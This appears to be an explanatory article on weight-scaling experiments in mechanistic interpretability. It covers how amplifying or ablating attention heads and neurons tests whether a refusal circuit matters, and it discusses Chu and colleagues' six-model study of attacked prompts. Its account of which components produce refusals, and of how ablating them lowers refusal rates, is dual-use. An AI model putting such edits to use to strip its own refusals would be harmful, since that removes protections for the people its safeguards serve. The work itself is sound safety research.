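# Scaling Weights to Test Whether a Language Model Circuit Matters

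## Circuits and what it means for one to matter

In a weight scaling experiment, a researcher picks out a few internal parts of a trained language model, multiplies the weights that set the strength of their output by a constant, and measures whether some behaviour of the model grows or shrinks. Weights are numbers that are set during training and fixed afterwards. The experiment belongs to mechanistic interpretability, the field that tries to work out which computations inside a neural network produce which behaviour. Researchers use it to check findings that a small group of parts, called a circuit, is responsible for something the model does.

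Suppose someone asks a chat model how to get into a neighbour's email account, and the model declines. A researcher believes that a circuit of a few dozen parts produces the refusal, doubles the weights of those parts, and finds that the model now declines more often. How strongly this result supports the claim that the circuit matters depends on what the parts are and what "matters" means.

### What the parts of a transformer do

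The language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps a vector, a long list of numbers, for each token position. Each vector starts as a stored representation of its token. A stack of layers then adds to it, one layer at a time, and at the end the model converts the vector at the last position into a score for every possible next token. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls this running vector the residual stream and describes it as a communication channel, because it does no processing of its own and layers affect one another only through it.

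Each layer has two halves, an attention half and a multilayer perceptron (MLP):

$$r' = r + \mathrm{Attn}(\mathrm{Norm}(r)), \qquad r'' = r' + \mathrm{MLP}(\mathrm{Norm}(r'))$$

Here $r$ is the stream as it enters the layer, and Norm rescales it to a standard size before each half reads it.

The attention half moves information between positions. It consists of attention heads that run side by side. Each head decides how much to draw from each earlier position, mixes information from those positions accordingly, and ends up with a short vector $z_h$, often 64 or 128 numbers long. A matrix belonging to that head, its output projection $W^O_h$, then turns $z_h$ into a vector of full length. Textbooks usually stack the results of all the heads and multiply them by one large matrix. Elhage and colleagues point out that cutting the large matrix into one block per head gives exactly the same answer,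 which makes the heads' separate contributions visible:

$$\mathrm{Attn} = \sum_h W^O_h z_h$$

The MLP half works on one position at a time and consists of neurons, typically four times as many as the stream has dimensions. A neuron takes a weighted sum of the numbers in the stream and passes it through a non-linear function, which yields a single number, its activation $a_j$. That number multiplies a fixed vector, the neuron's column in a matrix known as the down-projection:

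$$\mathrm{MLP} = \sum_j a_j \, W^{\mathrm{down}}_{[:,j]}$$

A neuron's activation determines how far it moves the stream along the direction set by its column. For example, a neuron with column (0.2, −0.1, 0) and activation 3 would add (0.6, −0.3, 0) to the stream.

Heads and neurons compute different things, but each adds a vector to the same shared sum. We call a single head or neuron a component, and the vector it adds its write. *Weight Patching* (2026), a paper on locating behaviours in a model's weights, uses heads and individual neurons as its basic units and treats both as additive updates to the stream.

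The residual stream is a simple sum, but *How the Residual Stream is (Not) Linear*, a short critical note, points out that adding a vector at one layer does not change later layers in a correspondingly simple way. Later layers read the altered stream through the rescaling step and the neurons' non-linear function, and attention heads also carry the alteration to other positions. Doubling a write changes the stream at that point by a known amount, but it takes an experiment to find out whether the model then declines twice as often, slightly more often or not at all.

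### Four ways to interfere with a component

Ablation replaces a component's output with something uninformative, such as zero, a value from an unrelated prompt, or the component's own average. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, freeze each deleted part at its mean activation over the training text.

Activation patching replaces a component's write in one run with the same component's write from a run on a different prompt. The two prompts usually differ by a word or so, as in "How do I get into my neighbour's email account?" and "How do I get into my own email account?" Copying a head's write from the second run into the first removes whatever that head contributed because of the word "neighbour's". Copying in the other direction shows whether the head's contribution can cause a refusal where there was none.

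Steering adds a chosen vector to the residual stream at a chosen strength, regardless of what the components are doing. To steer towards refusal, a researcher can use the refusal direction, which is the average difference in the stream between the model's responses to harmful prompts and to neutral ones.

Weight scaling multiplies the weights behind a write (a head's output projection, or a neuron's column in the down-projection) by a constant, the scale factor α. The write is unchanged when α is 1, disappears at 0, grows above 1, and reverses direction below 0. The edit only rescales what the component already writes, so a neuron with zero activation still adds nothing. In steering, by contrast, the researcher supplies the direction.

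### How researchers propose a circuit

*LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale* (Tigges, Hanna and colleagues, 2024) defines a circuit as the smallest subgraph of a model that is faithful to its behaviour on a task. The nodes are attention heads and whole MLPs, and the edges carry the output of one component to another. A circuit is faithful if the behaviour survives when researchers corrupt everything outside it. The paper's standard example is the sentence "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to", which a competent model completes with "Mary". The researchers feed the rest of the network activations from a version in which Mary gives the drink. If the model still answers "Mary", the circuit is faithful. Circuits are often so small that this test corrupts more than 95% of the model's edges.

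Finding the right few components is laborious because models have so many. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (Li and Subramani, 2026) compares five models, each with between 234 and 1,188 attention heads and MLP blocks and between 229,376 and 350,208 individual neurons. Patching components one at a time takes a separate run of the model for each, so researchers often use attribution scores, which estimate the effect of patching. A common method multiplies the difference in a component's activation between the two prompts by the gradient, the rate at which the answer would change if that activation changed slightly. The method scores all components at once, and averaging the gradient over several points between the two prompts improves the estimate.

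These estimates can be wrong, though. Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024) found two ways the basic version gives low scores to components that matter, and they recommend using attribution as a first filter, followed by real patching. In Li and Subramani's comparison of two newer attribution methods, switching the method changed the circuit more than switching the task did. They measured overlap as the number of components two circuits share divided by the number that appear in either. For the same task in the same model, the two methods' circuits of heads and MLP blocks overlapped by only 0.23, while the circuits that one of those methods found for two different tasks overlapped by 0.56.

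Other proposals start from the observed activity of components. Chu, Sun and Weng (2026), in *From Detection to Refusal*, picked some heads because their attention shifts to a harmful word when it replaces a harmless one, and other heads and neurons because their outputs point along the refusal direction. Such scores measure a component's activity while the model refuses, but not whether the model would have refused without it. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, make the same point using refusal as an example. If activations at some layer predict refusal, then refusal can be decoded from that layer, but the layer doesn't necessarily compute it, since something earlier in the network may cause both the activations and the refusal.

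A proposed circuit is a hypothesis, then, and it needs a test that changes something.

### Four things "the circuit matters" can mean

Go back to the email request, and suppose the proposal names a set of heads and neurons as the source of the refusal.

One claim is that the behaviour *needs* the circuit, so that without those components the model would give the instructions. The obvious test is ablation, but studies differ in how large an effect they require. *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit* (2026), which studies how models match verbs to subjects, counts a component as necessary if ablating it drives the model's preference for the correct verb to near zero. Li and Subramani require only that removing the circuit do more damage than removing a random set of the same size and make-up, because removing any components damages a network to some extent.

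A second claim is that strengthening the circuit is enough to produce more of the behaviour. When a researcher turns the components up, the model declines a version of the email request that had been worded to avoid a refusal. This is weaker than what the field usually means by sufficiency. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability for AI safety, defines a component as sufficient if the behaviour occurs when only that component is active. Gao and colleagues ran this stricter kind of test on small, specially trained models. They froze every neuron outside the circuit at its average activation, and the model still did the task. They also deleted the circuit alone, and performance collapsed, so the circuits were necessary too. When a researcher only strengthens a circuit, the rest of the model is still running and may be producing most of the behaviour.

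A set of components can be sufficient to produce a behaviour without being necessary for it. For example, a group of heads that ordinarily adds little to refusals might still cause them at triple strength, while the model's everyday refusals might depend on other components. Joshi and colleagues treat inferring necessity from sufficiency as a common error, because intervening on a set of components can change a behaviour even when other pathways are equally capable of producing it.

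The third claim is that the effect is *specific*. After the edit, the model should still explain how to recover one's own email account, do arithmetic and write clear sentences. Without this condition, the other results are hard to interpret, because a model damaged enough to produce gibberish also stops giving break-in instructions. A circuit can be necessary for a task without being specific to it. Li and Subramani found that ablating a task's own circuit of heads and MLP blocks usually did real harm to performance on that task. But it reduced accuracy by only 0.7 percentage points more than ablating other tasks' circuits with one attribution method, and by 5.4 points more with the other. The circuits largely consisted of the same MLP blocks, which the model seems to use for nearly everything. Circuits made of individual neurons were much more specific, but less consistent across examples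 of the same task. With the first method, components shared by at least half of a task's examples made up a median 88.6% of each example's circuit at the level of heads and MLP blocks, and 3.9% at the level of neurons.

The last claim is about the *path* a signal takes through the circuit's components. Chu and colleagues, for instance, propose a chain in which some heads detect harmful wording, neurons carry and strengthen the signal, and later heads turn it into a refusal. If doubling the detecting heads produces more refusals, the signal may have travelled down that chain, but it may also have gone straight to the output or through components outside the proposed circuit. To distinguish these possibilities, a researcher has to intervene on the connection itself, for example with path patching, which changes what one component receives from another and leaves its other inputs alone.

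*How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) describes a toy case in which two tests give different results. An early head takes in the word "Nobel", and a later neuron takes in "Peace". Corrupting parts of a working run shows that the head, the neuron and both words are necessary. Restoring parts of a corrupted run, one at a time, identifies only the neuron, because its output alone is enough to bring the behaviour back. Both results are correct, but a researcher who ran only the second test and took the neuron to be the whole circuit would miss most of it.

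Such overstatement may be common. Joshi and colleagues reviewed 186 claims in 50 interpretability papers and judged that roughly half could be read as stronger than their evidence. The figure is uncertain because it comes from a pilot study that graded verbs such as "encodes" and "mediates", and they acknowledge that this wording may be only a habit of the field. Their rule for claims about refusal is still useful. If intervening on some components changes refusal, researchers can say that it does so under the conditions tested, but not that those components are *the* refusal mechanism.

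### Scaling as a "mechanistic probe"

Chu and colleagues use "architecture-preserving weight scaling as a mechanistic probe" to test the functional relevance of their refusal circuit. In six models, scaling up the circuit's weights raised the average share of safe responses under attack from 43.2% to 69.7%.

"Architecture-preserving" means that the edit changes only the values of weights the model already has. It adds no layers or parameters, so the edited model performs the same operations as the original and uses the same computing resources. Fine-tuning would fit this definition, so Chu and colleagues also rule out further training. An architecture-preserving edit can still ruin the model's answers.

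The word "probe" is slightly misleading here, because in this field it usually means a small classifier that reads information from a model's activations without changing them, whereas weight scaling changes them deliberately. "Functional relevance" naturally means how much a behaviour depends on a component when the model runs normally. That is closest to the claim that the behaviour needs the circuit, while scaling a circuit up most directly tests whether more of it is enough to produce the behaviour.

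The technique was in use before the phrase. In *Characterizing Mechanisms for Factual Recall in Language Models*, Yu, Merullo and Pavlick (2023) told models a false capital ("The capital of Poland is London") and then asked for the capital. In Pythia-1.4b, a small open model, they found one head that promoted the memorised answer, Warsaw. They scaled its value vectors while the model ran, which has the same effect on the head's output as scaling its output projection by the same factor. Scaling by −0.7 raised the share of answers that followed the prompt from 26% to 86.2% over 62,992 prompts and reduced the share of memorised answers from 43% to 4%.

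That is a very large effect for an edit to one head, but it does not cleanly test whether the head is needed, because a factor of −0.7 goes further than removing the head and makes it push against the memorised answer. Scaling the same head up had a much smaller effect, raising memorised answers only to 50%. When Yu and colleagues applied the edit to a dataset of facts from many domains, both kinds of answer became rarer and invalid answers became more common, possibly because the head's weights mostly promote geographical words. In a footnote to their account of the head, they say they do not mean that the role they describe is its only one, or that no other head has the same role.

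## What multiplying a component's weights does

An attention head writes the vector $w = W^O_h z_h$ to the residual stream. It computes $z_h$ before the output projection comes into play, so multiplying $W^O_h$ by a scale factor α leaves $z_h$ as it was, and the new write is

$$(\alpha W^O_h)\, z_h = \alpha w = w + (\alpha - 1)\,w$$

The edit adds α − 1 further copies of whatever the head was writing anyway. Neurons work the same way, because scaling a neuron's column in the down-projection leaves its activation alone:

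$$a_j\,(\alpha\, W^{\mathrm{down}}_{[:,j]}) = w + (\alpha - 1)\,w, \qquad w = a_j\, W^{\mathrm{down}}_{[:,j]}$$

Chu and colleagues doubled the output projections of the heads in their refusal circuit, which adds one extra copy of each write, and multiplied the neurons' columns by 1.5, which adds half a copy. A factor of 0 removes the original copy. Yu and colleagues scaled the head promoting "Warsaw" by −0.7, which removes 1.7 copies. Su, Kempe and Ullrich (2025), in *From Concepts to Components*, picked five heads that they associated with a concept such as "San Francisco" or "French", and multiplied the heads' writes by −1 to suppress the concept and by 10,000 to amplify it.

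The formula gives the exact change only at the point where a component writes. A weight edit acts at every token position of every prompt, and it also affects later layers. If a researcher scales one head in layer 10 and another in layer 20, the first edit changes the residual stream that the layer 20 head reads, so that head's $z_h$ changes too. Once the edited model generates a different token from the original model, the two models are also continuing different texts.

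### The other weights of a head or neuron

A head also has value, query and key weights, and a researcher could scale any of them. At token position $i$, the write is

$$w_i = W^O_h \sum_j A_{ij}\,(W^V_h x_j + b^V_h)$$

where $x_j$ is the normalised stream at position $j$, $A_{ij}$ is the share of the head's attention that goes to that position, and $b^V_h$ is a constant vector, the value bias, which many models leave out. Without the bias, only the product of $W^O_h$ and $W^V_h$ affects the write, and Elhage and colleagues treat the two matrices as a single map. Scaling the value weights by α then does exactly what scaling the output projection by α does.

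There are two exceptions. If the model has value biases, scaling $W^V_h$ alone leaves the bias at its old size, whereas scaling $W^O_h$ scales the head's whole output. (Yu and colleagues scaled the whole value vector, so this exception doesn't affect their result.) The second is that heads share value weights in many recent models, to save memory. *Gemma 2* (2024), a Google DeepMind technical report, describes models whose heads share values in pairs. In the smaller of the two models in the earlier report, *Gemma* (2024), all eight heads in a layer use the same value weights, so scaling them would scale that layer's entire attention output. Each head still has its own block of the output projection, so it is safer to edit that block instead.

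Query and key weights, by contrast, determine the attention shares $A_{ij}$. The head multiplies queries and keys to get a score for each position, then applies a softmax, which turns the scores into positive shares that sum to one. If a head can attend to only two positions, with scores of 1 and 0, their shares are 0.73 and 0.27. Doubling the query weights doubles the scores, and the shares become 0.88 and 0.12. The head then copies a different mixture of information, and its write may change direction without getting larger. A factor of 0 makes all the scores equal, so the head stays active and averages evenly over every position it can attend to.

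For neurons, the equivalent question is whether to scale the up-projection, the weights that a neuron uses to read the stream. The answer depends on the neuron's non-linear function. ReLU passes positive inputs unchanged and sets negative ones to zero, so scaling the up-projection by a positive factor is the same as scaling the column. A negative factor is different because it makes the neuron active on inputs that previously gave zero. With GELU, a smooth relative of ReLU, the output doesn't scale in proportion to the input. Doubling the input from 1 to 2 raises the output from 0.84 to 1.95, which is more than double, but doubling it from −1 to −2 changes the output from −0.16 to −0.05, which shrinks the write to less than a third. Many current models use SwiGLU, which multiplies two readings of the stream, one of which (the gate) first passes through a non-linear function. Scaling the weights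 for the other reading is equivalent to scaling the column, but scaling the gate's weights is not.

These equivalences have an awkward consequence for anyone who hopes to judge components by the size of their weights. Kim (2026), in *Same Function, Different Trajectory*, lists the pairs of matrices in a transformer that can trade size. A researcher can multiply the value weights by any positive $c$ and divide the output projection by $c$, and the model gives exactly the same answers:

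$$\left(\tfrac{1}{c}\,W^O_h\right)\left(c\,W^V_h\right) = W^O_h W^V_h$$

The same offsetting rescaling works between queries and keys, between the up- and down-projections of a ReLU network, and between the linear branch and the down-projection in SwiGLU. It does not work between the up- and down-projections of a GELU network. When heads share values, all the heads in a group need the same $c$, and biases need a matching adjustment.

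So a head with a huge output projection may contribute no more than one with a tiny output projection, since its value weights may be correspondingly small. Once training is over, only the product of the two matters, but their individual sizes affect any further training. When Kim rescaled pairs this way in a saved model of 123.8 million parameters and resumed training, the loss barely changed at the restart, but the final perplexity (a measure of how badly a model predicts text) was 3.78 points higher.

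Multiplying a head's output weight has the same effect however the head's overall scale is divided between its value and output weights. Suppose one version of a one-dimensional head has a value weight of 4 and an output weight of 0.5, and another version has these swapped. Both multiply their input by 2, and doubling the output weight makes both multiply it by 4. Adding 0.5 to the output weight would instead double the first version's output but increase the second's by only an eighth.

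### From ablation to amplification

Let $F(\alpha)$ be some measure of the behaviour when a researcher scales a component by α, for instance the probability that the model refuses. Zero ablation compares $F(1)$ with $F(0)$, and doubling compares $F(2)$ with $F(1)$. If $F$ is smooth, each difference is the total of the slopes along the way:

$$F(1)-F(0)=\int_0^1 F'(\alpha)\,d\alpha, \qquad F(2)-F(1)=\int_1^2 F'(\alpha)\,d\alpha$$

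The two tests measure parts of the curve that meet only at α = 1. They give the same answer if the curve is a straight line, but otherwise a researcher can't work out one part from measurements of the other.

An older measure of importance is the slope at the point where the stretches meet. Michel, Levy and Neubig (2019), in *Are Sixteen Heads Really Better than One?*, wanted to know how many heads a trained model could lose. They attached a variable $\xi_h$ to each head's output, with 1 for normal operation and 0 for removal, which makes $\xi_h$ a scale factor under another name. Their importance score is the average steepness of the loss $\mathcal{L}$ (the model's error on an example $x$) as this variable changes:

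$$I_h = \mathbb{E}_x\left|\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}(x)}{\partial \xi_h}\right| = \mathbb{E}_x\left|\mathrm{Att}_h(x)^{\top}\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}(x)}{\partial \mathrm{Att}_h(x)}\right|$$

Here $\mathrm{Att}_h(x)$ is the head's write. The right-hand side multiplies each number in the write by the rate at which the loss responds to that number, and adds up the results. If the slope on some example is 2, making the head 1% stronger raises the loss on that example by about 0.02. One forward and one backward pass give this slope for every head. The attribution scores that researchers use to propose circuits come from nearly the same calculation. These scores equal the slope with respect to α, up to a sign, when the researcher uses zero in place of the second prompt's activation. Averaging the gradient over several points estimates the integral above.

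Michel and colleagues take the absolute value on each example before averaging, because otherwise examples on which a head helps would cancel those on which it hurts. This makes sense for deciding which heads to delete, but the resulting score has no sign, so we can't tell from a high score whether turning the head up would improve the behaviour or damage it. Their removal experiments found both helpful and harmful heads. When they removed 96 heads one at a time from a translation model's encoder (the part that reads the source sentence), only 8 removals changed translation quality by a statistically significant amount, and half of those improved it.

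The slope can also be a poor guide to ablation. *Entropy Meets Importance* (2025), a paper on pruning heads, uses the same score as the leading term in an upper limit on the damage from removing heads. A second term grows with the square of the change and depends on how sharply the loss curves. When the loss curves a lot between 1 and 0, the slope at 1 predicts very little about the effect of ablation. Still, Michel and colleagues found the score useful as a rough ranking. By deleting the lowest-scoring heads first, they could remove 20% of the heads in the translation model and 40% in BERT, a model for classifying text, with no noticeable loss. This worked better than ranking heads by the measured effect of removing each one alone. That effect is a poor guide to what happens when many heads are removed, partly because the remaining heads may make up for a single missing one.

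An example with invented numbers shows how far the curve can bend. Suppose one head pushes towards refusal on two versions of the email request. The log-odds of refusal are the logarithm of the chance that the model refuses divided by the chance that it doesn't, and the logistic function $\sigma(u) = 1/(1+e^{-u})$ turns them into a probability. On the plain request, the head adds 6 to the log-odds and the rest of the model adds −2, so multiplying the head's contribution by $\alpha$ gives a refusal probability of $p = \sigma(6\alpha - 2)$. On a version whose wording hides the purpose, the head adds 2 and the rest of the model adds −6, so $p = \sigma(2\alpha - 6)$.

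| | Plain request | Disguised request |
|---|---|---|
| Log-odds of refusal | 6α − 2 | 2α − 6 |
| Probability of refusal, head ablated (α = 0) | 0.12 | 0.002 |
| Probability of refusal, normal (α = 1) | 0.98 | 0.018 |
| Probability of refusal, head doubled (α = 2) | above 0.999 | 0.12 |
| Slope of the probability at α = 1 | 0.11 | 0.04 |

On the plain request, ablating the head lowers the probability of refusal from 0.98 to about one in eight, while doubling it has little effect because the probability is already close to 1. On the disguised request, ablation lowers the probability by only 1.5 percentage points, which a test on a few hundred prompts could easily miss, but doubling makes refusal more than six times as likely. A researcher who only doubled the head on plain requests, or only ablated it on disguised ones, would wrongly conclude that it contributes nothing. The slope at 1 can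 also mislead. On the plain request, it implies that ablation would lower the probability of refusal by 11 percentage points, but the actual drop is 86.

Much of this is due to the choice of measure. If the researcher instead records the loss, $-\log p$, with refusal as the right answer, ablation raises it by 2.11 on the plain request and 1.98 on the disguised one, although the drops in probability were 86 points and 1.5 points. But the slopes of the loss at α = 1 are −0.11 and −1.96, so an importance score based on the slope would be about eighteen times as high for the head on the disguised request. In log-odds, the curves are straight lines, and ablation and doubling agree perfectly.

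This is a decent reason to record log-odds, or some other unbounded score, alongside any refusal rate. The comparison would still be imperfect, since a real model's log-odds may not follow a straight line either, partly because every layer begins by rescaling its input.

### Normalisation weakens everything else

In most current models, the rescaling step is RMSNorm. Leaving aside a learned multiplier for each coordinate, it divides a vector by its root mean square:

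$$\mathrm{RMSNorm}(r) = \frac{r}{\sqrt{\tfrac{1}{d}\sum_{i=1}^{d} r_i^2}}$$

If a component writes (0, 1) to a two-dimensional stream and everything else adds up to (3, 0), the total is (3, 1). The root mean square of the total is $\sqrt{5} \approx 2.236$, and the next layer receives the total divided by this number, which is (1.342, 0.447). Doubling the component's write changes the total to (3, 2) and raises the root mean square to 2.550, so the next layer receives (1.177, 0.784).

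The component's coordinate has grown by 75%, not 100%, and the other, unedited coordinate has shrunk by 12%. As α grows, the component's coordinate approaches 1.414 and the other approaches zero, so with a large enough factor, later layers receive almost nothing but the one component's output. In a case like this one, amplifying a component therefore both strengthens its write and weakens everything else. If the model refuses more often after the edit, the weakened part may be responsible. For example, it may have carried the content of the request, and the model may be refusing because it can no longer process that content properly.

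The side effect can also run the other way. Suppose the rest of the stream is (3, 1) and a component writes (−1, 0), partly cancelling the large first coordinate. The total is (2, 1), which normalises to (1.265, 0.632). Doubling the write gives (1, 1), which is already normalised. The second coordinate, which the component doesn't write to, has therefore risen by more than half, from 0.632 to 1.

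Menary, Kaski and Freitas (2024), in *Transformer Normalisation Layers and the Independence of Semantic Subspaces*, analyse the general version of this problem. A head may need only one kind of information from the stream, such as a token's position. But the model divides the whole stream by one number before the head reads it, so the strength of that information depends on everything else in the stream. In small transformers trained to add numbers, they found that changing the sizes of the vectors by up to about 10% made a head that had been concentrating on one token switch to another about 1% of the time. That is reassuring for small edits, but an α of 2 on several dozen components may change sizes by more than 10%, and results from addition models may not hold for chat models.

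All this assumes a model that adds each write to the stream directly and normalises only what a layer reads. Chu and colleagues' equations have this form. Other models also normalise what a layer produces, an arrangement that *Peri-LN* (2025) studies under that name. *Stability of Transformers under Layer Normalization* (2025) lists OLMo 2, Gemma 2 and Gemma 3 among the models that use it. *Order-Level Attention Similarity Across Language Models* (2025) writes out the attention half of Gemma 2, and the important point is the order of operations. The model first sums the outputs of all the heads in a layer, then divides the sum by its own root mean square, and only then adds the result to the stream:

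$$r' = r + \mathrm{RMSNorm}\Big(\sum_h W^O_h z_h\Big)$$

In such a model, the simple formula for scaling fails. The numbers from the earlier example apply here if (0, 1) is one head's output and (3, 0) is the sum of the other heads' outputs in its layer. Doubling the head's output projection raises what that head adds to the stream from 0.447 to 0.784. It also lowers what the other heads add from 1.342 to 1.177, even though their weights are unchanged and no later layer is involved. Doubling every head in the layer would double the root mean square too, so what the layer adds to the stream would stay the same. A single neuron usually makes up so little of its layer's output that doubling it hardly affects the divisor, so the simple formula is more accurate for neurons.

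Su and colleagues used a factor of 10,000 in a Gemma 2 model, so its effect depends on whether they scaled before or after the output normalisation. They describe their intervention as equivalent to multiplying output-projection weights, which puts it before the normalisation, although their equation for the update omits that step. In the two-dimensional example, a factor of 10,000 would raise the head's contribution from 0.447 to 1.414, just over threefold, and reduce what the other heads in the layer add to almost nothing. A factor of 100 would do practically the same. In a model without output normalisation, a factor of 10,000 would make the head's contribution 10,000 times larger, and it would dominate the residual stream. Their factor of −1 is much easier to interpret, because the example's sum becomes (3, −1), which has the same root mean square, so the head's contribution reverses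 while the others keep theirs. The same α can therefore have different effects in different architectures, and comparing models at equal α makes sense only if they normalise in the same places.

Gemma 2 has one further limit at the end of the model, where the function $30\tanh(s/30)$ squeezes the scores for the next token into the range from −30 to 30. A score of 20 becomes 17.5 and a score of 40 becomes 26.1, so a component that doubled a token's score from 20 to 40 would raise the final value by only about half.

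### Scaling several components at once

Researchers usually scale the parts of a circuit together. If the parts work side by side, their extra copies add up in the stream, but if one part feeds another, the factors multiply. Suppose a head that detects harmful wording writes a signal $s$, and a later head reads the signal and writes $ks$ towards refusal. If a researcher doubles both, the detecting head writes $2s$, and the later head reads $2s$ and writes $2 \times k \times 2s = 4ks$. Three doubled components in a row would multiply the signal by 8. Chu and colleagues chose factors of 2 for detecting heads, 1.5 for neurons and 2 for refusal heads. Together, these would multiply a signal that passed through all three by 6, if each stage responded in proportion to its input.

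Real stages only do so approximately. Normalisation dampens the growth, neurons bend their inputs, and if the signal reaches the later head through its attention scores, it changes where the head looks and needn't enlarge its write at all. But even if every stage were perfectly linear, joint scaling would not give a straight line. With the same α on every component and chains at most two components long, the output is

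$$F(\alpha) = c_0 + c_1\alpha + c_2\alpha^2$$

where $c_0$ comes from routes that avoid the scaled components, $c_1$ from routes through one of them and $c_2$ from routes through two. Ablating the set removes $c_1 + c_2$, and doubling it adds $c_1 + 3c_2$. With $c_1 = 2$ and $c_2 = 1$, ablation subtracts 3 and doubling adds 5. The more a circuit consists of chains, the more amplification will exaggerate it relative to ablation.

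A researcher can test for a chain by scaling two components separately and then together, and checking whether the joint effect is larger than the sum of the separate effects, but this works only on a linear measure, which a refusal rate is not. Suppose a model refuses a disguised request with log-odds of −4, a probability of 0.018, and two unconnected heads each add 2 to the log-odds when doubled. Doubling either head alone raises the probability to 0.12, a gain of 10 percentage points. Doubling both raises it to 0.5, a gain of 48 points. The joint gain is more than twice the sum of the separate gains, even though the heads are unconnected, because the logistic curve gets steeper as the probability approaches 0.5.

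### How scaling resembles steering

In *Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering* (2023), the steering vector is the difference between the model's activations on two contrasting prompts, multiplied by a coefficient. *Continuous Interpretive Steering for Scalar Diversity* (2026) describes the usual arrangement, in which researchers compute the vector once and use it for all inputs, varying only its strength.

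Scaling also adds a vector, $(\alpha - 1)\,w(x)$, where the write $w(x)$ depends on the prompt. A neuron always writes along its own column, so scaling it is equivalent to steering along that column with a strength proportional to the neuron's activation. Suppose a neuron with the column (0.2, −0.1, 0) has an activation of 3 on the request to break into a neighbour's email and 0.2 on the request to get back into one's own. Scaling by 1.5 adds (0.3, −0.15, 0) to the stream in the first case and (0.02, −0.01, 0) in the second. Steering along the same column with a fixed strength would add the same vector in both cases.

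Wang and Veitch (2025), in *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, make this correspondence explicit for a broader class of edits. They change an output-projection matrix by adding the product of two trained vectors, $b$ and $a^\top$, so that the stream gains

$$\langle a, o\rangle\, b$$

where $o$ holds the combined outputs of the heads before projection. The vector $b$ plays the part of a steering vector, and the inner product $\langle a, o\rangle$ sets its strength anew for each input. Scaling a neuron's column is an edit of just this type to the down-projection, with the direction and the reading already fixed by the model. Scaling a head is less restricted, because a head can write in as many independent directions as $z_h$ has entries, and which of them it uses depends on the text.

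As a test, scaling has the advantage of giving the researcher fewer choices than steering, so there is less opportunity to introduce a behaviour that the components had nothing to do with. *Activation Scaling for Steering and Interpreting Language Models* (2024) draws the same contrast for activations, where multiplying a vector by a number changes only its size and sign, while adding a steering vector can also change its direction. In models of up to 1.5 billion parameters, rescaling a few activation vectors was often enough to flip an answer from right to wrong or back.

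But the choice of components brings some of that opportunity back. Let $d$ be a direction of length one in the stream, such as the refusal direction. Scaling a set of components pushes the stream along $d$ by

$$\sum_i (\alpha_i - 1)\,\langle w_i(x), d\rangle$$

where the inner product measures how much of component $i$'s write lies along $d$. (This counts only the direct push, not what later layers make of it.) Chu and colleagues chose their refusal heads and safety neurons by this very inner product. They averaged it over the model's responses to harmful prompts and kept the components with the largest positive values. Scaling those components up is then bound to push the stream towards refusal, on average, on prompts like the ones they used for the selection. That follows from arithmetic before anyone looks at a single answer.

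When refusals go up, the result confirms that pushing along the refusal direction produces refusals. It is weaker evidence that refusals ordinarily come from these heads and neurons. This objection applies less to the detecting heads, which Chu and colleagues chose by where they attend, not by what they write. Su and colleagues also chose heads by their alignment with a concept's direction, but they used the cosine, which ignores the size of a write. A head with a tiny, well-aligned write can therefore be selected, even though doubling it would hardly change the residual stream.

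Scaling could still differ from ordinary steering because its effect depends on the prompt. A circuit that responds to harmful requests should write strongly towards refusal on those requests and weakly on harmless ones, so doubling it should have little effect on responses to harmless requests. The selection doesn't guarantee this, because Chu and colleagues averaged the inner product only over responses to harmful prompts. A component that writes towards refusal on every prompt would score just as well.

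One way to find out is to split each write into its average over many prompts and the remainder:

$$(\alpha - 1)\,w(x) = (\alpha - 1)\,\bar{w} + (\alpha - 1)\,\big(w(x) - \bar{w}\big)$$

The first term on the right is the same for every prompt, so it is an ordinary steering vector that a researcher can add to the residual stream of the unedited model. If adding it raises refusals as much as scaling did, on both harmless and harmful requests, the circuit's response to the request contributed little to the effect. If it raises refusals of harmful requests much less than scaling did, the part of the component's output that varies with the prompt caused much of the effect.

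## Strengthening a refusal circuit in six models

The refusal study by Chu and colleagues is the most detailed experiment in scaling a circuit up. They used six open chat models with 4 to 8 billion parameters: LLaMA-3, LLaMA-2, Mistral, Guanaco, Qwen2.5 and Qwen3. None of them normalises a layer's output before adding it to the residual stream, so the simple formula for scaling holds.

### Choosing the heads and neurons

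The selection starts from 51 pairs of prompts. The prompts in each pair have the same length and differ by a minimal change that makes one request harmful and the other harmless. In an example from Chu and colleagues, one prompt asks how to make a bomb using everyday items, and the other has "model" in place of "bomb".

A detection head should attend more to "bomb" than to "model". The score for a head $h$ is

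$$D_h = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{1}{|T|}\sum_{t\in T}\Big(A^h_{nt}(x_{\text{harm}}) - A^h_{nt}(x_{\text{neut}})\Big)\right]$$

where $T$ is the set of positions at which the prompts differ, $n$ is the last position in the prompt, and $A^h_{nt}$ is the share of the head's attention that goes from the last position to position $t$. If a head gives 12% of its attention to "bomb" and 3% to "model", the difference for that pair is 0.09, and the score is the average difference over all the pairs. It records only where a head looks. A head could attend strongly to "bomb" and then write something that has nothing to do with refusing.

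For the other components, the researchers let the model answer both prompts in each pair. They average the residual stream over the tokens of each answer and subtract one average from the other, which gives a refusal direction for every layer $\ell$:

$$d_\ell = \mathbb{E}\big[\bar r_\ell(y_{\text{harm}}) - \bar r_\ell(y_{\text{neut}})\big]$$

Here $y_{\text{harm}}$ and $y_{\text{neut}}$ are the two answers and $\bar r_\ell$ is the averaged stream. Each head or neuron $i$ then gets a score for how far its own write points in this direction while the model answers the harmful prompts:

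$$c_i = \mathbb{E}\big[\langle \bar w_i(y_{\text{harm}}),\, d_\ell\rangle\big]$$

where $\bar w_i$ is the component's write averaged over the tokens of the answer. If the direction is (2, 0) and a head writes (0.5, 3) on average, its score is 1, and the 3 doesn't count. The highest-scoring heads are the refusal heads, and the highest-scoring neurons are the "safety neurons".

A refusal to discuss bombs differs from instructions for building a model in length, layout and subject, as well as in whether the language model complied, and the direction $d_\ell$ contains all of these differences. In addition, Guanaco gives safe responses to only 64% of plain harmful prompts, so many of its answers to the harmful half of the pairs are probably not refusals.

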